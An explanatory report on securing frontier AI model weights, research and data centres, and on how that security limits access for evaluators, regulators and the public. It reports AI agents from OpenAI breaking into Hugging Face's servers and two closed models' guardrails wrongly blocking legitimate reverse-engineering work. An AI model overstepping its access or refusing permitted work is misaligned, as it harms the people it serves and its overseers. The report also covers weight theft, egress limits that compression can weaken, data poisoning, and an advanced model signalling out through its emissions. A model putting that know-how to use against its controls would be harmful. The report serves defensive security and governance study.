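# Security hardening of high-value AI assets and its effect on access and oversight

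## What is being protected, and who needs access to it?

Security hardening means making an asset harder to steal, alter or disrupt. The measures can be technical, such as encrypting a file, physical, such as posting guards at a door, or organisational, such as forbidding any one employee to act alone. Developers of advanced AI have commercial reasons to take these measures, and national security officials have their own reasons for wanting them to do more. But customers, researchers, independent testers, regulators and the public all need something from the same systems, and measures that keep out spies can keep them out too. How much they do so depends on what is being protected, which attackers have to be stopped, and what sort of access everyone else needs.

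### Four assets

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, treats the weights as the most critical thing to secure because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the model's internal layout, which may be possible to infer from the file itself. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor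 Justin Cappos calls the safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights. He was talking about open-weight models, whose developers publish the file on purpose, but the same would apply to a stolen copy.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They are hard to guard because they exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. RAND points out that a model's architecture contains far less information than its weights, so an engineer can memorize it and leave with it, and that many more people need to know it. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and most work with a model does not require reading the raw file, so a company can restrict access to the weights while its staff go on using them. To protect its know-how, the company has to keep some staff from discussing it with colleagues.

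Data centres house the thousands of processors on which companies train and run their models. The last asset is the executives, directors and officials who decide whether to train, release or withdraw a model. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, but an attacker who can influence a chief executive may not need to steal the weights.

Security specialists group possible harms by the property an attacker destroys. Confidentiality is lost when an unauthorized person reads or copies something, integrity when someone changes it without authorization, and availability when authorized users can no longer use it.

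| Asset | Theft (confidentiality) | Alteration (integrity) | Disruption (availability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies the file and runs the model without safeguards | A saboteur plants a hidden behaviour, and the developer ships it | An intruder deletes or scrambles the file |
| Algorithmic insights | A rival learns a training method | Someone slips an error into research code, and later models inherit it | Researchers lose their code and records |
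| Data centres | An intruder reads data off machines or cables | Someone tampers with chips or their built-in software | An attack on the power supply halts training and service |
| Decision-makers | An eavesdropper learns what a board plans | A bribe, a threat or a forged briefing changes a decision | Violence or a cut line leaves nobody able to decide |

RAND covers only one of these twelve cells, the theft of weights (including attempts to mimic them), and does not address integrity or availability. Its ratings are now the usual standard for AI security, but they do not measure whether a saboteur could alter a model or shut down the building that houses it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view. It names the poisoning of training data as a threat alongside theft, and the top item on its list is a national strategy to deter states from stealing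 or sabotaging AI assets.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. A system reaches one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, when it can withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

| Class | Who attacks | An illustration | Matching level |
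|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries out leaked passwords | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | A lone hacker who scans many firms for out-of-date software | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee who copies files before leaving | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | An intelligence service that breaks into a developer as one target among many | SL4 |
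| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A service that spends years building tools against a single company | SL5 |

The levels are based on a list of 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. RAND asked 32 experts, from government, the security industry and AI companies among others, how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A defence is first required at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it stops. For example, if an attack scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it becomes a requirement at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are of this general kind, probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states.

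The levels are structured expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and work by stealth. A company whose own government was willing to use state power against it would have a much harder time.

### Kinds of access

Engineers need the most access because they write the code, start the training runs and change the weights. Safety researchers inspect a model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does. They may have to modify a copy, but not the version that customers use. Customers send requests and get answers, and never hold the weights. Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Their access can be black-box (they can only query the model), grey-box (they can also see some of its internals) or white-box (they can examine all of its internals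 and retrain it).

Regulators and boards of directors mostly want to know what tests a company ran, what it found and who approved the release. For this they need documents and people obliged to answer their questions more than they need access to the model. The public needs enough information to judge the risks a company is taking on its behalf.

Very few of these people need access that would let them take the weights, which is a good reason to think the two aims are often compatible, though it doesn't guarantee that they are. To a security team, every authorised person is also a possible route for an attack, and RAND's 38 attacks include "organizationally approved access" and vendors who hold information. Even a customer's narrow access can be useful to a rival. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires some of its abilities without seeing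 the weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, extracted billions of tokens from American models in this way. If that is right, protecting the weights better would not have helped, and the available defences apply to customer access.

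Guardrails on AI models can also hinder legitimate security work. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face investigated partly with open-weight models because the guardrails on two of Anthropic's closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack.

### Oversight, transparency and accountability

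Oversight is the power to examine other people's decisions and have them corrected. Overseers may be inside the company, as a board is. Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about an asset or a decision, and accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. People often use the three words interchangeably.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how transparency and accountability can exist separately. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and promised a technical report in the coming weeks. Until that report appeared, the committee could ask questions whose answers were not public. To the extent that it could also impose consequences, there was accountability with little transparency. Publication alone provides transparency with little accountability, since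 anyone can read a report but no reader can dismiss the people responsible. A week later OpenAI added that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. Such assessors can examine what happened, but oversight also requires someone else to have the power to order corrections.

### Where security and oversight conflict

Many security measures are also useful for oversight. A log of who opened the weights, and when, helps to catch a spy and also lets a board find out who changed a model the night before its release. An integrity check compares a file's digital fingerprint with an earlier one to detect tampering, and an evaluator can use the same fingerprint to confirm that the model on sale is the one she tested. Two-party authorisation requires a second authorised person to approve any sensitive action, which restrains a reckless executive as well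 as a bribed engineer.

Secrecy limits what people can learn about a model. A company can conceal that the model exists, refuse outsiders entry, or practise compartmentalisation, in which each person sees only the part their work requires. These measures reduce what a thief can learn, but they also keep information from people who might otherwise object.

The conflict between security and oversight is thus mostly about confidentiality, because a regulator wants the model unaltered and the data centre running just as much as the security team does. Even the security measures that can help oversight have conditions, since logs are useful to a supervisor only if the supervisor may read them, and a second approver provides little check if they owe their job to the first.

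People who work in AI security seem to accept that security and oversight overlap. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for the field. Sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh, one place above tamper-proof hardware for model weights. These results deserve some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the firm's market.

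### The record of thefts and leaks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that there had been at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These statements are compatible because a leak need not involve a break-in. RAND's cases are a language model from Meta, which appeared online in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's leaked through a customer with early access, so both developers had already shared copies outside the company. These leaks are evidence against giving outsiders the weights, but they tell us little about the risk from outsiders who work with a model without receiving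 a copy.

Whether the December 2025 statement still holds depends largely on a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it revised this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, in the wording of Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). (A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider.) The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, takes "incomplete models" to mean incomplete model weights.

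On a strict reading, that is a publicly documented compromise of weights, so the old sentence needs amending, though it is not clear by how much. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports theft by a financially motivated criminal group. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the intruders copied the models or only gained access to them, and whether "incomplete" means the models were partly trained or only partly present. These were also customers' models on a hosting service, and at least one affected customer, the software company Notion, was using Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights are public anyway. As of December 2026, one can still make the narrower claim that nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's complete, closed weights.

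The empty public record is weak evidence that no such theft has taken place, because it would look roughly the same either way. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most advanced intruders typically go unnoticed for years. The Fireworks notices show the same problem on a small scale, since the company revised its account of what the intruders had reached about a month after first giving it.

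Many reports of "stolen AI" describe theft of access to a model rather than theft of its weights. In what Google's investigators call LLMJacking, criminals hijack a company's paid access to a model and resell it. Greig cites cases in which victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

Most assessments of how the leading developers would fare against a determined state are unpublished. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, also puts both short of a full SL3.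 In her view, a higher level would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving employees less access, all of which could slow the companies' work. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

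## How are model weights protected?

A developer that serves customers runs copies of the model's weights on many machines, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. Most defences therefore reduce the number of copies, restrict who and what can access them, or limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

The usual scheme for protecting model weights comes from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 attacks and defines five security levels. Few of the attacks are hypothetical. RAND listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out. Otherwise, it listed the attack only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched for cases that are not public. The attacks fall into nine categories, from running unauthorised code to recruiting staff. Good protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a company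 that patches all its software can still lose the weights through a forgotten backup.

Each level keeps the measures of the level below and adds more, and the added measures restrict people who have legitimate reasons to be near the weights. RAND does not list these people, but they are mostly easy to identify from the measures.

### Central storage and a second approver

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as passwords with a second factor, fairly regular software updates and a log of who opened sensitive files. It stops amateurs and hardly inconveniences the staff. SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers who are not targeting one company in particular. The weights must stay on servers, so engineers can no longer keep a copy on their laptops for convenience. The company also tracks every copy on its network, and visitors to the data centre have to sign in. RAND treats this centralisation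 as a precondition for many later measures, since a company can't control access to copies it doesn't know about. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

SL3 adds insiders and organised criminals to the list of threats, so the company has to treat its own staff as possible thieves. Authorised users no longer handle the weights file directly. They work through a software interface that allows a few simple operations and makes copying difficult. A researcher who needs another operation has to persuade a colleague to build it. Sensitive actions require a second person's approval. The company also limits how many requests one set of credentials can make, which can affect heavy users as well as thieves. At this level, RAND calls for monitoring the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

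RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should keep access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces would considerably ease the trade-off between security and access. That seems right, because fifty people who can only send requests through a narrow interface may well be less dangerous than five who can copy the file.

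SL3 also calls for an elite external team to attack the company's defences, with access to their design and code, and to test what a malicious employee could do. These testers study the security system rather than the model, so they can't replace outside evaluators. But their work does show that a company can become more secure by letting outsiders examine its defences closely.

RAND said in 2024 that its security levels were not a complete standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in 2026, comes much closer to one for SL3. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attacks that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many security teams already use. It designed the set so that a company could introduce it in stages within six to 12 months.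 A company that started on the day of publication, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027. This timeline is a judgement about what is feasible, and it would be more convincing if a company had met it.

### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic has described how it introduced protections of roughly this kind. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards according to what a model can do. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed this tier, though it had not established that need. ASL-3 has one set of safeguards against misuse by customers and another against theft of the weights.

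Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes four of the more than 100 new security controls in some detail. One is two-party authorisation. An employee who wants access to the weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account still has to deceive a second person, and has to do so again when the permission expires.

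Another control is software allowlisting, which means that company devices run only approved programs. Traditional antivirus software blocks programs known to be harmful, whereas an allowlist also blocks new malware because nobody has approved it. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware. The drawback is that employees have to wait for approval before they can use a new tool.

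Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing the code around its weights and security systems. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and some changes need additional reviewers. To avoid slowing engineers down, the company uses its AI model, Claude, to help review routine changes. Anthropic says the new rules have not significantly slowed engineering, but it gives no measurements.

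The remaining control is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the protected environment. Explaining it takes some arithmetic, so it has its own section below.

The ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that do not specifically target Anthropic. It excludes states that do target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines broadly as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore covers only insiders who have no such access and cannot request it. Two-party authorisation surely makes it harder for sophisticated insiders to steal the weights too, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough to stop them.

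RAND's SL3 covers insiders without this exception. The two standards have similar names, but a company could meet ASL-3 while falling short of SL3. A Financial Times report in December 2026 put Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is compatible with the company's statement a year and a half earlier that it had implemented ASL-3. Whether Anthropic met ASL-3, its own standard, is disputed.

Anthropic also offers evidence of the effort it puts into security. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the standard's expected range of 5 to 10 per cent. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. The company said it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them, a useful admission because a rule with many exceptions protects much less than its wording suggests.

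### How an egress limit works

Anthropic calls its egress limit, a cap on the flow of data out of a protected environment, the more experimental of its controls. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic explains that the limit turns the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. Most legitimate outgoing data, such as answers to questions, is tiny by comparison. Under the cap, a thief must either move the file slowly or use so much of the available capacity that someone notices.

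The transfer time is the amount of data divided by the transfer rate. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (a million megabytes) and the company caps the rate at 1 megabyte a second, stealing them takes a million seconds. The invented figures below show how the result differs for a thief, a researcher and a public service.

| What leaves | Amount | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, under the cap | 1 terabyte | 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
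| A researcher's measurements, under the cap | 200 gigabytes | 1 megabyte a second | 2.3 days |
| Text from a public service | 1 terabyte | 40 megabytes a second | 6.9 hours |

The cap gives the security team time to notice a theft but does not prevent one. If the team has a one in ten chance of spotting the thief on any given day, it has about a 70 per cent chance of doing so over 11.6 days and about a 3 per cent chance over seven hours.

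The researcher in the table has to wait 2.3 days for her own results. Her data are a fifth of the size of the weights, so she will wait a fifth as long as the thief at any cap. If the company lowered the cap to about 32 kilobytes a second to make a theft take a full year, she would wait 73 days. The better solution is to export less. If she can analyse the measurements inside the protected environment and take out a 2-gigabyte summary, she waits 33 minutes at the original cap, and the thief still needs 11.6 days.

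A public service can't use this solution, because its product is the text it sends out. A service that sends its customers 40 megabytes a second transmits as much data as the entire weights every seven hours. Any cap high enough to serve those customers would also let a thief copy the weights within seven hours. The operator could divide the service among 40 sites and cap each at 1 megabyte a second, so that a thief who controlled one site would again need 11.6 days. But the operator would then have to guard 40 sites, each with its own copy of the weights, and a thief who got into all of them would still need only seven hours.

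*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens any egress limit because it reduces the amount of data a thief has to move.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Based on the arithmetic, they may have disagreed partly because the effect depends on where the limit is applied. An expert thinking of an internal research cluster could reasonably favor a limit that would look unworkable to someone running a popular chatbot.

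In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary and did not disclose the rate. It expected to lower the rate enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an intruder deep inside its systems. The company said that setting a limit required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a limit enforced only there.

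### Isolated networks

SL4 is meant to defend against the standard operations of leading state agencies. The company isolates the machines that store the weights and stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It adopts confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on them. The same hardware may let outsiders test a model without seeing it. Staff may not bring their own devices near the machines, and the company enforces strict lists of approved programs and vets its investors. RAND also lists "preventing third-party access" among its personnel measures, and it expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3 does.

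The experts also disagreed about defences against state attackers. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, which are the measures on which a company would most like clear advice.

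At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, although RAND makes an exception for copies in production use. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design for such a network. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical members include security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The design is meant to defend against an operation with roughly 1,000 people, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion.

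The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, has no link to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several sites, even offices in a city, if they all meet strict construction rules. Encrypted lines connect the sites, and the data on each line pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

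The Weight Enclaves are walled-off parts of this network that hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. (They are different from secure enclaves, which are a feature of a chip.) Training and running the model both happen there, and so does interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. No network link may join two enclaves directly, and hardware limits how fast data can leave one. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted disks.

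A researcher in such a company would write her code in the outer zone, where she could run some quick experiments in a confined environment before the code had passed full human review. To run it on the weights, she would submit it for testing and a cryptographic signature, because the chips inside the enclave would run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclave, so she could not type a command there, look at the result and type another. Her results would come back through the egress limit, perhaps as a summary. Any sensitive operation on the weights would need two people, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

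New data also need checking, since someone may have altered them to corrupt a model. They stay in a separate staging area while software screens them, and people review anything it flags. Thiergart and colleagues require this screening but concede that even the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they call for more research.

This design suits research much better than it suits a public service. A company that uses its models for its own research can keep the researchers' questions, the model's answers and the experiments in the outer zone, so very little has to leave the network. Thiergart and colleagues designed the network mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, because they expect such a developer to get a growing share of a model's value from internal use. They also suggest ways to send less data out of an enclave. For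 example, the strongest model could write only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could carry it out.

The public cannot reach anything in the SL5 Network, so a developer could not sell access over the internet to a model kept only there. The developer could run a second copy outside the network, but thieves would then have reason to target that copy instead. SL5 in this form therefore excludes paying customers, employees working from home, and outside evaluators connecting remotely. RAND identified the same problem in 2024 and recommended developing special hardware that would let a model serve users while keeping its weights secure.

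Some important parts of the design are unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen the egress limits, and they assume that the weights will remain much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. They don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against a state, even with two encryption devices. If nobody can, training a model across several sites may become impractical. The best alternative they offer, which they call speculative, is to exchange data once a day on disks. Commercial AI chips also fall short of their requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on the separate processor that controls the chips, and the manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

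### What developers commit to and what they claim

According to Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3*, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards under its original 2023 policy, including some against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. Version 3 changed this arrangement. Anthropic now commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre. These protections include the security controls of May 2025, which are therefore now a minimum for such models.

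For security beyond the minimum, Anthropic now relies largely on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. The roadmap lists the aim of preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models, which is broader than ASL-3's focus on theft alone, but the commitment is worded more weakly. GovAI notes that once a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant roadmap goals. A company can pursue a goal for years without reaching it. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals and not commitments. That is fair, although outsiders can at least compare published goals with what happens.

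In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals on the roadmap by launching some planned "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from either achievement which attackers the company can now keep away from its weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, does provide for external review of the company's Risk Reports.

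In 2024 RAND cited Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as voluntary schemes that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, and observed that such schemes had not yet set out concrete plans for security. The same Financial Times report rates OpenAI's current position as level with Anthropic's. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind all contributed to the SL5 Standard as individuals. The draft warns that an acknowledgement does not mean endorsement, so their contributions do not commit any of these companies to building such a network.

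| Standard | Insiders it covers | State attackers it covers | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Those who cannot obtain access to systems that process weights | Only those not targeting the company | Anthropic says it implemented the standard in May 2025 |
| RAND's SL3 | Insiders in general | None specifically | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it in December 2026, according to the Financial Times |
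| SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | Insiders in general, with graded vetting | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A draft, with a target of 2028 or 2029 |

The two companies are hard to rank on this evidence because Anthropic has said which controls it introduced, while the newspaper's sources were judging which attackers a company could stop. A company can have a long list of controls and still fail against a determined criminal group if it applies them badly or grants too many exceptions. RAND proposed common security levels partly because companies that define security for themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. Developers could all report against its list of 262 controls, and an outside auditor could then check their answers.

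## How are data centres protected, and who can still inspect them?

An egress limit does little good if a thief can walk into the building and carry out the disks. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues therefore adapt ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Their version protects model weights and company secrets instead of classified information, and the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the finished building. The barriers also affect people who repair the machines, check the fire exits or live next door.

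### From the fence to the rack

A visitor might pass a perimeter fence, a guarded entrance and a controlled outer area before reaching what the draft calls a Red Zone. These outer layers give guards more chances to notice an intruder. Every machine with a network connection to protected information must be in a Red Zone. Other parts of the building can be Black Zones, which have no such connection. People enter a Red Zone through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them.

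The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken, soundproofed shell. Windows are allowed only if a safety code requires them, and they must not open. Motion detectors cover the inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers.

Computers can also leak information through faint radio signals and changes in their power use, which a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes interpret. Defences against this, which the US government calls TEMPEST, include metal shielding, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process the weights get a second shield, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues worry about spies, but also that an advanced model could vary its own emissions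 to send messages out. Their *Open Questions* include whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

The company vets staff in five tiers, according to how close their work brings them to the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the company also interviews people in the top two tiers and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has limits and that companies may need government help with it.

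A saboteur who can't get past the guards may still be able to tamper with equipment before it arrives. Buyers are therefore supposed to look for counterfeit parts, screen the outside engineers who develop the hardware, and hold subcontractors to the same rules as suppliers. They also test a sample of AI chips to confirm, for example, that each one refuses unsigned code. Sampling is a good way to find a faulty design, but it can easily miss a few doctored chips. If someone has tampered with ten chips in a delivery of 50,000 and the buyer tests 500, the chance of finding one is only about 10 per cent, even if the test never misses a doctored chip.

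### Why builders have to decide years ahead

The first version of the SL5 Standard covers only measures with long lead times, because these are hard to add later. A company can introduce a second approver fairly quickly, but it cannot easily build a continuous metal shell around a hall full of running machines. Chips take longest because the manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises the design, and a customer who asks later has to wait for the next generation. For ordinary secure buildings, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 4*, an archived manual for contractors, similarly tells organisations to consult the department's security staff early to avoid the cost of a retrofit.

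Companies also have to decide early which threats to guard against. Thiergart and colleagues would apply different parts of the US rules depending on whether a site guards only against theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage and theft of algorithmic insights.

The same reasoning applies to inspection. Putting the water meters, generators and records office outside the Red Zone costs little while the building is being designed. If they are inside, every later visit by an inspector becomes a security problem. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company's certification of its own building gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

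### Attacks from the air

Shielded walls and interlocking doors offer little protection against drones. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 online services went down. According to Mint's *Decoded*, AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered using copies elsewhere.

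On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. According to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the attack affected only about one customer in 20 because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, and then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Three Yandex supercomputers were at the affected sites. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 was the first year in which destructive drone strikes on data centres became commonplace.

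The strikes seem to have led to more advice than construction so far. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most industry standards focus on keeping people out. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment, hang nets that hinder aerial reconnaissance, and install radar. But aviation law usually forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, so active defence mostly falls to the state. After the Yandex strikes, Russia's digital minister said he had talked to the defence ministry about protecting the sites, according to a Moscow Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Russian Tech Giant Yandex’s Connectivity “Collapses” As Kiev Targets Data Centers* (2026).

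The usual recommendation on siting is to keep copies of data in several regions, as MiroHost did. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* notes that laws requiring data to stay within one country can prevent this. An analyst quoted in the article also expects the attacks to make investors warier of the Gulf.

Disclosure has been patchy. AWS first said that "objects" had hit one of its sites, and confirmed a day later that they were drones, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Even specialists don't know the extent of the damage at Yandex, according to one cited in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report. Silence is reasonable in the first days, because an attacker could use a detailed damage report to decide whether to strike again. That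 reason weakens with time, and customers need to know fairly soon whether their data still exist.

### Which facts help an attacker

The strikes also show that a data centre gains little from hiding its address, because it is an enormous building with a large power connection and cannot be moved. Disclosing a fact helps an attacker only if the fact is useful and hard to get in some other way. Many of the facts that operators withhold are not useful to an attacker, easy to find elsewhere, or both.

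| Fact | Value to an attacker | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard rotas, alarm layouts, cable routes | High | Security auditors and emergency services, in confidence |
| Weak points in backup power or cooling | High, for a saboteur | Grid operator and safety inspectors, in confidence |
| Second-by-second electricity use | Some, since it can hint at what the machines are doing | Grid operator, in confidence |
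| Exact location of a finished site | Low, because satellites can see it | Neighbours and local government |
| Yearly electricity and water use, noise | Very low | Neighbours and regulators |
| Tax breaks, existence of a secrecy agreement | None to speak of | Voters |

Whether information about a data centre is sensitive can depend on its level of detail. A spy could learn almost nothing about a model from a yearly electricity total, but might learn something from a very fine-grained record of the current. Operators can also fairly object that a public database saves attackers some work by collecting facts that are harmless individually. This objection supports leaving out a few columns, but probably not the yearly water total.

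Secrecy about military customers is harder to judge. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the AWS sites supported enemy intelligence. According to Antena 3's summary, the legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. People who live nearby have good reason to want to know whether a data centre meets those conditions, but an enemy would want the same information. Secrecy about these customers therefore serves a security purpose, even though it leaves the neighbours unable to judge the danger they are in.

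### Contractors and safety inspectors

Technicians who replace failed parts need to reach the machines, but not to read the data on them. SL5 would require encryption to keep the data from them and an escort whenever they enter. The company also logs everything a visitor does. The escort rule is justified because a contractor alone with a rack could attach a device to it, but it means that repairs have to wait for an escort.

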